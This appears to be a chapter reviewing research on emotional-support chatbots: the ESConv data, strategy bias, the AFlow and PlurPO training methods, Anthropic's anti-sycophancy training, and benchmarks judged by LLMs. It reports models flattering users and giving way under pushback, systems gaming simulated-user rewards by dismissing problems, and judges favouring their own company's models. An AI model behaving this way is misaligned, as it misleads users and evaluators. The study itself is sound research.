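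| Providing suggestions | 16% | "Maybe leave him a note before you go." |
| Self-disclosure | 9% | "My husband used to do that too." |
| Reflection of feelings | 8% | "You sound hurt as well as angry." |
| Information | 6% | "Many couples agree to pause a row overnight." |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 6% | "So he went to the sofa before you'd finished?" |
| Others | 18% | "I'm glad you wrote." |

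Supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, an order that therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study found lacking in chatbots. Models can learn it from examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small chatbot, BlenderBot, on the conversations and had people talk to both versions. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned version 73 times and the original 20 times. They also preferred it to a version that chose its strategies at random, by 56 to 36, so some of the benefit came from using a strategy at the right moment.

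ESConv has gaps that matter more now than in 2021. Each conversation is a single meeting between strangers, so the dataset can't teach a model to notice that a user is describing their third quarrel about lateness in a month. The person the help-seeker is upset about never takes part, and no label records whether the supporter was fair to that person.

The collection also contains little warranted disagreement, because its designers deliberately left it out. They adapted a three-stage theory of helping (exploration, insight and action). Insight often means reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour. The designers considered this difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters, so they replaced the insight stage with comforting. For the same reason, they dropped "challenging", which means pointing out discrepancies and irrational beliefs. This caution was sensible with crowdworkers,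 but a model trained on their conversations will see many examples of comfort and advice and few of well-judged challenge.

The quality checks may have added to the problem. Liu and colleagues kept conversations largely according to how understanding and relevant the help-seeker found the supporter, and whether the help-seeker felt better by the end. A supporter who simply agreed that the boyfriend was selfish could have passed these checks. In the conversations they kept, average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, but this is weak evidence of how well such chats usually go, since a fall in distress was one of the criteria.

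Some of what supporters did well would be odd in a chatbot. Nearly one message in ten disclosed something about the supporter's own life, but a chatbot has no such experiences to share. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that professional counselling norms discourage self-disclosure, though it is common in peer support. It therefore treats ESConv as a record of ordinary people helping each other, which fairly describes what a model can learn from it.

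### Models with favourite strategies

The labels made it possible to measure which strategies a model overuses. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, stopped ESConv conversations partway through and had models choose the next strategy and write the reply. They compared each choice with the human supporter's. From the mismatches they calculated a preference score p for each strategy, using the Bradley–Terry model that the *HEART* researchers also used for their rankings. The scores average 1, and their spread gives the model's bias:

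B = √( sum of (p − 1)² over the eight strategies / 8 )

A model with no favourite kinds of support would score 0. The version of ChatGPT then current scored 1.38 and Llama 2 70B scored 0.47. GPT-4 matched the human choices best overall but did worse in the exploration stage, when supporters mostly ask questions. According to *SweetieChat* (2024), which builds on this work, the models favour offering hope, reassurance and suggestions.

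Asking ChatGPT to reconsider its own answers raised its bias score to between 1.53 and 1.60, while showing it four examples lowered the score to 0.82. For the most effective fix, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a second, smaller model on ESConv to choose the strategy, and ChatGPT wrote the reply. This lowered the bias score to 0.36 and raised a measure of agreement with the human choices from 13.5 to 21.1 out of 100. Human raters tended to score replies higher when the bias was lower.

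Even 21.1 is a low score, partly because the test is strict. A supporter who asked a question could often have reflected a feeling instead without harm. The test also allowed only one strategy per reply. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) counts two or more in 17.7% of supporters' turns in a later version of ESConv with 1,300 conversations. When *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) let models combine strategies, the models still had preferences, but no single strategy dominated, and most models asked questions often.

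So the one-strategy rule probably exaggerated the bias. It can't explain all of it, since the chatbots in Scholich and colleagues' study had no such rule and still asked half as many questions as therapists.

More balanced fine-tuning data may not be enough to remove these preferences. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the preferences begin in pretraining. Yang and colleagues similarly found that most of the tendency to agree is in place before preference training. Zhou's team first fine-tuned a model on supportive conversations, then sampled several answers to each one. They rewarded consistency where the model sometimes chose the right strategy, and variety where it never did, so that it would try other strategies. This improved accuracy and balance on ESConv and on a second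 dataset generated by ChatGPT.

### Judging a reply by what comes next

Most training rates a reply as soon as the model has written it, before later turns can show whether asking a question helped. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) searched through possible continuations of a conversation to build preference pairs for individual turns (*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and passed credit from later turns back to earlier choices (*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*).

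The method uses one language model as the person in distress, one as the supporter and one as a judge. At each point in a conversation, the supporter tries different strategies and the simulated person answers each one, so the conversation branches. The judge scores the supporter's replies for empathy, quality of information, naturalness and effective use of strategy, with strategy use counting double. A strategy's value is the average score of up to three replies that follow it.

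The researchers then train the model to choose strategies in proportion to where they lead. In the ideal case:

probability of a strategy = total final reward reachable after choosing it / total final reward reachable from this point

Suppose the branches that begin with a question have a total reward of 6, those that begin with a suggestion 3, and those that begin with reassurance 1. The model should begin with a question 60% of the time, a suggestion 30% and reassurance 10%. Training only to maximise reward would push it towards beginning with a question every time, replacing one overused type of response with another.

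The researchers applied this method, AFlow, to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On ESConv, the trained model's choices scored 63.6 out of 100 for agreement with the reference strategies, compared with 59.5 for Claude 3.5 and 55.2 for GPT-4o. The researchers prepared the data differently from Kang and colleagues, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. AFlow's score fell to 47.5 when they removed the feedback on intermediate turns, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. In comparisons with GPT-4o, human experts preferred AFlow's replies 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 16.3% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but it is far larger than the one they trained.

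This is a reasonable way to teach a chatbot when to listen. It isn't designed to correct one-sidedness, since none of the judge's four criteria concerns fairness to someone outside the conversation. A reply telling the woman that her boyfriend has shown she is a low priority to him could score well for empathy and naturalness.

### When the user is simulated too

A more general worry is that a model trained against a simulated person learns what the simulation rewards. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier systems that use simulated users to plan dialogue. Two learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and two rely mainly on searching ahead. In emotional support, both reinforcement-learning systems were more biased towards a few strategies than an untrained model with a simple instruction. With GPT-4.1, for example, the bias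 rose from 1.38 to 1.61 for one and 1.80 for the other. The search-based systems usually had slightly less bias than the untrained model.

To find the cause, the researchers swapped the models that played the supporter, the user and the judge. Changing the simulated user altered the choice of strategies most, especially in emotional support. Giving the simulated users varied personalities did not solve the problem and often made it worse. When the researchers added inappropriate strategies to the list, the systems gradually adopted more of them during training. In emotional support, the systems learned to play down the person's problem and tell them what to do, because the simulated users responded well to both.

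AFlow was not among the systems tested, and some evidence supports it. It combines search with training that preserves variety, and its mix of strategies over a conversation resembled that of human supporters. Its scores hardly changed when Claude or Gemini ran the simulations instead of GPT-4o. But resembling ESConv's supporters on ESConv's own labels is only a limited success, and Zou and colleagues did not test whether real people in distress found the conversations more helpful.

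Another approach is to make the simulated people harder to help. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 supportive conversations with cooperative people and 1,000 with people who gave short answers, held things back or rejected help. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each set and on a mixture of both. The table shows the model's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, in Chinese conversations with difficult simulated people.

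| | Before training | Cooperative data | Difficult data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the problem before advising | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Validating without reinforcing a one-sided view | 2.80 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| Keeping the person engaged | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Improving the person's mood | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.42 |

Training on any of the three datasets helped, and difficult conversations helped more than cooperative ones on most measures. Exploration scores remained poor, though. GPT-5.4, which wrote the training conversations, scored only 2.04 for exploration in the same test, so training a model to imitate it is unlikely to produce good listening. Recordings of skilled human helpers might be better training data, but they are private and scarce.

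### Giving the absent person a veto

The method that most directly addresses one-sided support is Pluralistic Preference Optimization, or PlurPO, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in October 2026. They argue that models agree too readily partly because training focuses on the user and neglects everyone else whom the advice affects. Their method gives those people a say during training. It uses two copies of the same model, one that learns and one that stays fixed and acts as supervisor, and has four steps:

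1. The supervisor reads the user's message, lists the people whom the situation affects and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The learning model writes ten varied replies. It writes some in the ordinary way, some from the viewpoint of each affected person, and some after retelling the user's message in the third person.
3. The supervisor labels each reply as endorsing or challenging the user. It then plays each of the three people, as well as the user, and decides whether that person would accept the reply's stance or veto it.
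4. A reply that everybody accepts becomes the preferred one in a pair with a reply that somebody vetoed.

In the researchers' example, an academic is too busy to review papers for a conference and asks whether AI can write the reviews. The supervisor lists ten people and keeps the papers' authors, the organiser who oversees the reviews and the academic's partner. One candidate reply sympathises and recommends self-care. Another asks, "Don't you owe it to your fellow researchers to read their work?" The academic would accept the first, but the authors and the organiser veto it. The academic and the three other parties all accept the second, so the model learns to prefer it.

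If the simulated people voted, three who shared an interest could always outnumber the user. With a veto, each person, including the user, can rule out a reply but can't choose one. A reply that pleased the authors by insulting the academic should also fail.

The learning model then adjusts its parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] ) − (α / |w|) log π(w|x)

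Here x is the user's message, w is the preferred reply (the winner) and l is the vetoed one (the loser). π(w|x) is the probability the model being trained gives the preferred reply, and π₀(w|x) is the probability it gave that reply before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. |w| is the length of the preferred reply, included so that replies don't count more just for being long. The researchers set β to 0.1 and α to 0.5.

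The first part of the loss compares the two replies. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms inside the brackets are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and this part equals 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the vetoed one, the brackets contain 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and this part falls to 0.63. The second part depends only on the preferred reply and falls as that reply becomes more likely, so the model also learns to imitate it. After each round of training, the model writes new replies and the process repeats, for a total of three rounds.

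### How well the veto works

The table shows the action endorsement rate for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training. The tests used 1,000 requests for advice and 1,000 statements of harmful plans that were not used in the training.

| | Requests for advice | Harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 83% | 52% |
| No training, but told to consider the people affected | 68% | 13% |
| Trained to take the same stance as human replies | 89% | 8% |
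| PlurPO without vetoes (the model picks the reply it prefers) | 89% | 59% |
| PlurPO | 49% | 3% |
| Target | 50% | 0% |

The fourth row shows most clearly that the simulated objections are essential. There, the model trains on the same varied replies with the same loss but simply chooses between pairs of replies, and it ends up slightly more agreeable than before. The objections also did more than reward criticism, since in the first round somebody vetoed about 84% of the replies that challenged the user and about 85% of those that endorsed what the user had done.

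As in the earlier comparisons of chatbots with people, the percentages don't show how often a model takes a stance at all. Before PlurPO, the model explicitly endorsed the user in about 95 of the 1,000 requests for advice and disapproved in about 20. After PlurPO, it endorsed the user more often, in about 137, and disapproved much more often, in about 145. People endorsed the user in about 190 and disapproved in about 193.

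The researchers also trained three other small models: Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite-4.1-8B. Across all four models, the average rate of clearing Reddit posters whom the forum had judged in the wrong fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. On the test that presents each quarrel from both sides, the average rate of clearing both people fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. Random verdicts would clear both people 25% of the time, so the researchers checked whether the trained Qwen3-8B was guessing. It wasn't, but when it judged the same Reddit post twice, the two verdicts differed about a quarter of the time.

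Training a model to stay neutral worked much less well than PlurPO. The researchers rewarded another copy of Qwen3-8B for taking no position, and it did so in 96% of its replies to harmful plans. But it still accepted users' framing and validated their feelings far more than the model trained with PlurPO. When someone wrote that they had cheated on a girlfriend they didn't really love, the neutral model validated their feelings without discussing the cheating. The PlurPO model called the cheating a betrayal of trust and told the user they had a responsibility to talk to her honestly.

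That second reply is fairer to the girlfriend, but it isn't very comforting, at least in the part the researchers quote. They measured whether the model took the right side and still followed instructions, but not whether it remained kind. Training for emotional support would also need to reward comfort. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that a model can be both fair and comforting.

### The risk of overcorrection

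PlurPO made Qwen3-8B more likely to blame Reddit posters whom the forum had cleared. The model's verdicts were still more accurate overall than those of any alternative, because PlurPO corrected undeserved approval more often than it added undeserved blame. On the test with both sides of each story, the model blamed both people about as often as it cleared both, so its errors there didn't favor blame or approval. Its errors on the ordinary posts probably did favor one, since the figures from the check for guessing imply that about 69% of its verdicts were the same, presumably against the poster.

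The harm each kind of mistake does matters as well as average accuracy. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman that she was right to shout, she may be slower to apologise. Someone with an abusive partner may already be inclined to take the blame, and if the chatbot wrongly tells them they are at fault, they may stay. A developer might reasonably accept several cases of wrongly approving of a user's behaviour to avoid one case of blaming a victim.

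How critical the model becomes depends on settings that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose. With α at 0, Qwen3-8B endorsed users in 80% of its explicit stances on the advice questions they used for tuning. At 0.5 the rate was 57%, and at 0.8 it was 33%, well below the human rate of 53%. The rate also fell with every round of training, from 83% after the first to 45% after the third, and might well have kept falling with more rounds. The researchers picked α, the instructions and the number of rounds so that the model would match people on those questions, then used the same settings for every other test. So although PlurPO needs no human labels for individual replies, developers still need some human standard to decide when to stop.

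The training also had an unexpected side effect: in 27% of its replies to harmful plans, the model answered as if it were someone in the story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. It probably learned this from the replies written from other people's viewpoints. An extra round of training against such replies lowered the figure to 5%. Blank and colleagues describe a similar problem. All six methods they tried for learning from preferred and rejected replies passed on the larger model's habit of giving way to users, even though the replies themselves looked harmless. Since PlurPO also trains models on preferred and rejected replies, developers should test for habits they never meant to teach.

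It is also uncertain how well PlurPO would work in a commercial chatbot. The pairs that Qwen3-8B produced also reduced endorsement in a model four times its size. This is encouraging because producing the pairs is the expensive part. But the researchers trained a separate model for each of the four tests, using the same kind of messages as the test, so they haven't shown that one model can handle all four. With Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people vetoed every reply, leaving nothing to train on until the researchers adjusted the method. Granite already matched people's endorsement rate on the advice questions, so it needed no correction there.

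### Training on the moments when Claude gave way

Anthropic based training data on patterns in real conversations. In the study that found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, its researchers also looked at how users got Claude to change its answers. Some users criticised its first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. The researchers turned these patterns into synthetic scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this material in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

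This method is attractive partly because it targets pushback, and Claude was sycophantic more often in conversations where users objected. PlurPO's training examples end after one reply, so a model can't learn from them to hold its position when the woman insists for the third time that her boyfriend is selfish.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written Claude's side, and had to continue it. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview also improved on the earlier models. Both new models also did better on other kinds of personal guidance, though the new scenarios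 were only about relationships.

In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 disagreed with the user, saying that the messages themselves weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This response is about as close to calibrated challenge as any published example.

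It is less clear that the synthetic scenarios caused the improvement. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't make causal claims about this data without a comparison. That would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without the scenarios, which Anthropic could build, at least on a smaller scale, but outsiders could not. Claude also improved in other areas of guidance, perhaps because it learned a general lesson from the relationship scenarios, or because something else in the new model reduced sycophancy everywhere.

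The choice of conversations may also favour the new models. Suppose two equally good models each give way in a quarter of relationship conversations, but not in exactly the same ones. If a test includes only conversations in which the older model gave way, the newer one will look better, because the test leaves out many of its failures. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the selection if many of the chosen failures were Opus 4.6's. If they all came from older versions of Claude, the selection would be roughly as hard on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.7.

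On the other hand, continuing a conversation that is already sycophantic is harder for a model than ordinary use, so the new models' absolute rates of sycophancy are probably lower in everyday conversations than in the test. Having both models answer the same fresh random sample of messages would avoid both problems.

Claude also graded the replies in training, and Anthropic used automated graders to measure the results. If both graders miss the same errors, the model could learn to make those errors and the test would not reveal it. Anthropic's results cover only sycophancy and include no rate of unfair criticism, so they can't rule out that Opus 4.7 backs down less often partly because it has become harder to persuade when the user is right.

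### People the model knows only from the user

PlurPO simulates the boyfriend during training, but only from the woman's description of him. Suppose he came home late because his mother had fallen ill, and the woman doesn't know this or leaves it out. The simulated boyfriend then can't mention it, though it would be his strongest objection. The supervisor can only predict what a boyfriend in such a story would probably mind. That prediction is still useful, since most people would mind being called uncaring because of one evening. But the researchers acknowledge that it may rely on stereotypes about boyfriends.

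A simulated veto could also protect the wrong person. If the boyfriend had thrown a plate, he would presumably object to a reply that said she was right to leave. Under PlurPO's rules, his objection counts as much as anyone else's. The supervisor might identify the objection as unreasonable, but the method doesn't require it to. Before using PlurPO for emotional support, developers should test it on accounts of abuse and probably limit who gets a veto.

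Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited no participants, so they couldn't compare the simulated objections with real ones. Researchers could do this by asking both members of a couple to describe the same argument separately, simulating each partner from the other's account, and checking how often the simulated and real partners object to the same replies. If they rarely agree, PlurPO may still make a model less one-sided, but not because the model accurately predicts what the absent person would object to.

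The largest gap is in evidence about how these projects affect users. Only the oldest, by Liu and colleagues, asked people with problems of their own whether they felt better afterwards, and those people had been talking to other humans. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the action endorsement rate because the *Science* experiments had linked agreement to a lower repair intention, which is a good reason to expect some benefit from reducing that rate. But the later comparison with a neutral AI suggested that much of the effect came from disapproval. If so, a retrained model might help only users whose conduct it questions, and only if they keep talking to it afterwards.

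## How should a chatbot's support be tested?

A good test follows a chatbot through whole conversations, includes people who resist help, and penalises both unfair support for the user and unfair criticism. Four tests from 2026 each do part of this. In the two that measured these skills most directly, even strong models struggled to help people who resisted and to challenge users with good judgement. But language models played most of the people and did most of the scoring, and none of the tests measured what happened to anyone's relationship afterwards.

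### What a test has to catch

Many failures appear only later in a conversation. Nearly all the sycophancy failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the first reply, so a test of single messages would have missed them.

A test also needs cases with different right answers. Otherwise a chatbot would score well by always criticising the user, if every user in the test is at fault, or by always agreeing, if every user has been wronged. The table gives invented scores, from 1 to 5, for three chatbots on two versions of the same evening. In one, the woman's boyfriend came home two hours late, and in the other, he also threw a plate at her.

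| | Agrees with everything | Comforts, asks, then judges | Criticises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Finds out what happened before advising | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Treats the late boyfriend fairly | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Supports her leaving after the plate | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **4.25** | **2.5** |

A test of warmth alone would rank the agreeable chatbot first, even though it condemned a man for being late without asking why he was late. The average score ranks the better chatbot first but still gives the agreeable one a respectable 3.0, so researchers should publish the separate scores as well as the average.

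Fairness to the boyfriend needs its own score because he isn't there to object. One way to check it is to tell the chatbot the story from each person's side, but researchers have mostly used that method to get one-word verdicts, which don't show how a chatbot would talk to either person.

### People who are hard to help

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang and colleagues began with eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology. Each counsellor played difficult clients in conversations with three Chinese-language chatbots, rated the chatbots and gave an interview. They described clients who answer in a few words, reject help, hide the main problem, have unstable emotions, think in absolutes or hint at danger. They complained that many of the chatbots offered brief empathy and then advice, and that some took the client's side strongly enough to reinforce a one-sided view.

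The researchers then built a simulated seeker with most of these traits, leaving out the hints at danger. DeepSeek-V3.2 played each of 50 people twice, once with no special instructions and once as someone difficult. It held conversations of up to 20 turns with ten general-purpose models and seven built for emotional support. Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the 17 systems, including SoulChat2.0, which was built for emotional support.

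| | Keeping the person engaged: ordinary → difficult | Improving mood: ordinary → difficult | Balanced support: difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.94 → 1.82 | 4.88 → 1.52 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 → 1.70 | 4.98 → 1.38 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 → 1.20 | 3.42 → 1.08 | 2.88 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.66 → 1.12 | 3.24 → 1.02 | 2.82 |

With ordinary seekers, the leading models all scored so close to 5 that their results barely differed. With difficult ones, GPT-5.4 still scored 4.18 for sounding human, so its replies remained fluent even as the conversations went badly. Its score for balanced support means it usually avoided obvious sycophancy but didn't always introduce another perspective gently.

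The test itself causes part of the fall in mood. Before each of the difficult seeker's messages, the program had a 30% chance of making the seeker's mood worse and looking for a reason in the chatbot's last reply, however good that reply was. Over ten messages, the chance of avoiding this is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). When the researchers gave the seeker one difficult trait at a time, emotional volatility alone cut SoulChat2.0's mood score from 3.24 to 1.10, while resistance alone cut it to 1.90. Comparing chatbots that face the same difficult seekers is therefore more informative than the size of the fall.

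A test shouldn't simply count the questions a chatbot asks. Asking first is usually sensible, but a good supporter also notices when the person has had enough questions. In one conversation, a simulated man was caught between his mother and his wife, who disagreed about childcare. GPT-5.4 asked what was weighing on him most, and he asked what use that question was. GPT-5.4 agreed with his objection and suggested words he could use with each of them. GPT-4o kept recommending that he listen to both sides, which he said he already did every day.

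### Challenge as a skill

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots from 1 to 10 on each of ten skills, including calibrated challenge. For this skill, the judges look for replies that acknowledge the person's feeling before questioning their view, put the challenge as an invitation, use the person's own words and avoid flattery. Many other tests treat sycophancy as something to reduce, which a chatbot can do by being curt. Another of the ten skills, holding ambiguity, means staying with someone's uncertainty without hurrying to a solution.

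The researchers had 28 models talk to 500 simulated people for 20 turns each, in both Chinese and English. Each simulated person had some things they would say readily, others they would say only after feeling heard, a few that required deeper trust, and something that made them close up. One simulated woman was afraid that marriage would cost her control of her own life. In the researchers' illustration, the warmest-sounding reply is that her fear is normal and that the couple will be "so happy together". She closes up because she dreads being told that marriage is fine.

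This gives the benchmark a second measure that doesn't depend on how kind a reply sounds. A judge labels each turn, and fixed rules then determine how much disclosure the chatbot has earned.

To score the skills, the researchers used judges from three companies: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The judges favoured models from their own company by 0.2 to 0.3 points. An obvious remedy is to stop judges from scoring their relatives, but Opus was the strictest of the three, so excluding it would give Claude models an easier panel. The researchers kept all the scores and estimated each judge's leniency:

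score = chatbot's quality + judge's leniency + random error

In English, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge was 0.95 points, larger than the gap between the top chatbot and the one in 23rd place. A ranking that ignored which judges had scored which chatbots could therefore be badly wrong.

In English, GPT-5.5 (8.27), Claude Opus 4.8 (8.24) and GPT-5.4 (8.21) effectively tied for first, while GPT-4o scored 5.83. Even the best models were weakest at challenging people to the right degree and helping them manage their emotions. Empty encouragement and forced positivity were among the most common faults in almost every model.

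After adjusting for other abilities, Liu and colleagues found that models with higher scores for challenge drew out less disclosure (a correlation of −0.54 in English and −0.30 in Chinese), while those better at holding ambiguity drew out more (0.58 and 0.38). The simulation's rules may explain part of this, since they make the simulated people withdraw when a chatbot judges or lectures them. Still, a developer who rewarded only disclosure could end up training a chatbot never to disagree.

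No people took the test, so it can't show whether a score of 8 is better or worse than a sensible friend would get.

### When everyone is in the room

Chatbots usually get one person's account of a relationship. *RESCUE-BENCH* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow a relationship when everyone in it was present. The test used 191 clips from documentary-style recordings of therapy, 174 with couples and 17 with families. Ten models worked from written records of the clips and didn't talk to anyone. The models had to identify what a speaker felt, what the speaker thought of someone else and what pattern the interaction followed. They also had to predict when the therapist would step in, whom the therapist would support and how.

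The models did well on a speaker's own emotions, averaging 4.05 out of 5, and less well on the speaker's views of other people (3.58). They named the right relationship pattern only 40% of the time, and their first choice of strategy matched the therapist's 32% of the time.

In the family clips, models recognised 72.7% of cases of pursue and withdraw, in which one person presses for a response and the other retreats, but only 14.7% of cases of escalating conflict. The argument in which the woman shouted at her boyfriend and he went off to the sofa would fit pursue and withdraw, the pattern that models recognise best. If he had shouted back, they might have been less reliable.

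Even the 72.7% may overstate the models' ability, because a model that finds pursue and withdraw in nearly every clip will catch most real cases. Across all patterns, the models were on average about as accurate as a program that always gave the most common label. For couples, that was pursue and withdraw, at 38.7%, and the models averaged 40.2% accuracy. In the family clips, it was cooperation, at 41.9%, and the models averaged 41.2%.

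The family results come from only 17 clips, and the labels are open to dispute. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the labels and three annotators with PhD-level training corrected them, so some may still reflect one model's view of relationships. A chatbot can also ask a good question without naming a pattern. But the results give little reason to trust a chatbot's theory about a couple when it has heard from only one partner.

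### Who gives the rating?

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, compared ratings from inside and outside a conversation. They gave 32 models a standard questionnaire based on attachment theory, which describes how comfortable people are with closeness and how much they fear rejection. Twenty-six models answered as a secure person would, though the researchers caution that this doesn't mean the models have human emotions. They then instructed two of the models to behave in a secure, anxious, distant or fearful way.

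Ten model versions, some original and some instructed, talked to one another as friends or as couples. The model that brought up the problem gave ratings for feeling understood, safety, satisfaction and willingness to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 also rated the conversations as outside observers.

The participants gave higher ratings to conversations between friends, while the outside judges rated those between couples higher. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave emotional support, its conversation partners' satisfaction averaged 4.0 between friends and 3.9 between couples. One judge rated its support 4.1 between friends and 4.5 between couples, and the other rated it 4.6 and 4.8. The participants and judges answered different questions, and nearly all the participants were language models. The ratings therefore show that the choice of rater and question can reverse a comparison,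 but not how real couples feel.

GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions to act secure had the highest overall score, 4.45, compared with 4.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. This suggests that a reassuring manner raises scores more than good judgement does. None of the test's 11 measures covers fairness to someone outside the conversation.

To measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people, researchers can use the Social Sycophancy Scale, the questionnaire used to link apparent sycophancy with apparent empathy. Rehani and colleagues started with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and narrowed them to eight over three studies with 877 people.

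| Part of the scale | What the reader rates |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | The chatbot supported the user's view; it disagreed with the user (scored in reverse); it questioned the user's assumptions (scored in reverse) |
| Obsequiousness | It flattered too much; it seemed eager to please; it tried to win the user's favour |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation; it seemed excited to take part |

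The scale reliably distinguished chatbots told to flatter from those told to challenge, whether people or language models did the rating. A company could use it to check whether an update made its chatbot seem more fawning. It may be less sensitive to smaller differences between two ordinary chatbots.

The scale doesn't measure whether agreement was justified, so supporting the woman's decision to leave after the plate incident would raise a chatbot's score for uncritical agreement. A calm, courteous reply that condemns a boyfriend for being late would score low on obsequiousness and excitement, and readers often miss this kind of endorsement. The scale therefore works best alongside a check of whether the facts in the conversation justified the chatbot's reply.

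### Can models stand in for people?

Researchers often worry that simulated seekers are easier to help than real people. Zhou and colleagues provide a little direct evidence for this, though it comes from two graduate students, far too few to settle the matter. The students held 32 conversations with eight of the study's chatbots, and their ratings averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 from the simulated seekers for the same eight. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special instructions, the students' ratings averaged 2.8 and the simulated seekers' averaged 3.9.

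A simulation can also be too harsh. When the counsellors in the worst-case study played difficult clients, they gave the eight chatbots an average of 2.4 for improving their mood. The same chatbots averaged 1.0 with simulated difficult clients and an LLM judge. Scores also depend on which model plays the client. SoulChat2.0 scored 1.96 for engagement when GPT-4o played the difficult client, but 1.00 when Llama 3.1 8B did.

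Training the simulator on real messages helps it write like real users. In *CompanionBench*, this cut its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 40.6 to 17.4 on messages from users it hadn't seen. It is harder to predict how people would respond to excellent support, which they seldom get. Users opened up deeply in response to a good reply in only 2.28% of the turns in the real conversations, so *CompanionBench* had to add artificially generated examples.

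The evidence on LLM judges is just as mixed. The figures in the table are correlations, except for the share of identical scores in the second row.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLM judge and counsellors, ranking eight chatbots | 0.76 for avoiding repetition, 0.28 for empathy, 0.09 for mood |
| Hu and colleagues | LLM judge and human raters, comparing answers with a reference | Same score in 79.5% of 200 cases |
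| Zhou and colleagues | LLM judges and human annotators, ranking six chatbots | 0.545 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same scoring, run twice | 0.996 in Chinese, 0.953 in English |

Judges did best on narrow questions, such as whether a reply repeats itself or an answer matches a reference. The correlation for mood is so low partly because the judge gave every chatbot nearly the same very poor score. All these correlations are rough because they come from only eight chatbots. The counsellors didn't rate balanced support, so the score most relevant to one-sidedness hasn't been checked against their ratings. The last row shows only that the scoring is repeatable, and a judge can make the same mistake each time.

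People don't agree closely with each other either. Zhou and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's W, which was 0.971 for the two LLM judges and 0.579 for the four human annotators. These figures are hard to compare because the groups differ in size, but W can be converted into the average correlation between pairs of raters:

average correlation = (number of raters × W − 1) / (number of raters − 1)

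This gives an agreement of 0.94 among the LLM judges and 0.44 among the people. The LLM judges therefore agreed with the combined human ranking (0.545) about as well as people agreed with one another. The LLM judges may agree with each other much more closely because they are more careful, or because they share the same tastes.

One disagreement between the LLM judges and people suggests that the judges share a preference. The judges gave first place to a version of DeepSeek that was instructed to depend on other people's acceptance. In the 11 conversations where it gave support, they rated that support 4.8 out of 5 on average, while people rated it 3.6. This is a small sample, but overvaluing an approval-seeking chatbot is a particularly bad fault in a judge of sycophancy. LLM judges can also be too strict. The SycoDrift judge flagged more unwarranted agreement than people did. Using judges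 from several companies reduces favouritism, but it can't remove a preference that they all share, so researchers need to have people check the particular score they plan to report.

Culture complicates the choice of raters. The worst-case study was entirely in Chinese, and its researchers warn that the results may not carry over to places with other counselling norms. The man caught between his mother and his wife feared that speaking plainly would make him seem a disrespectful son, so GPT-5.4 softened the words it suggested for his mother. A rater from a family that argues openly might find the softer version evasive and score it lower.

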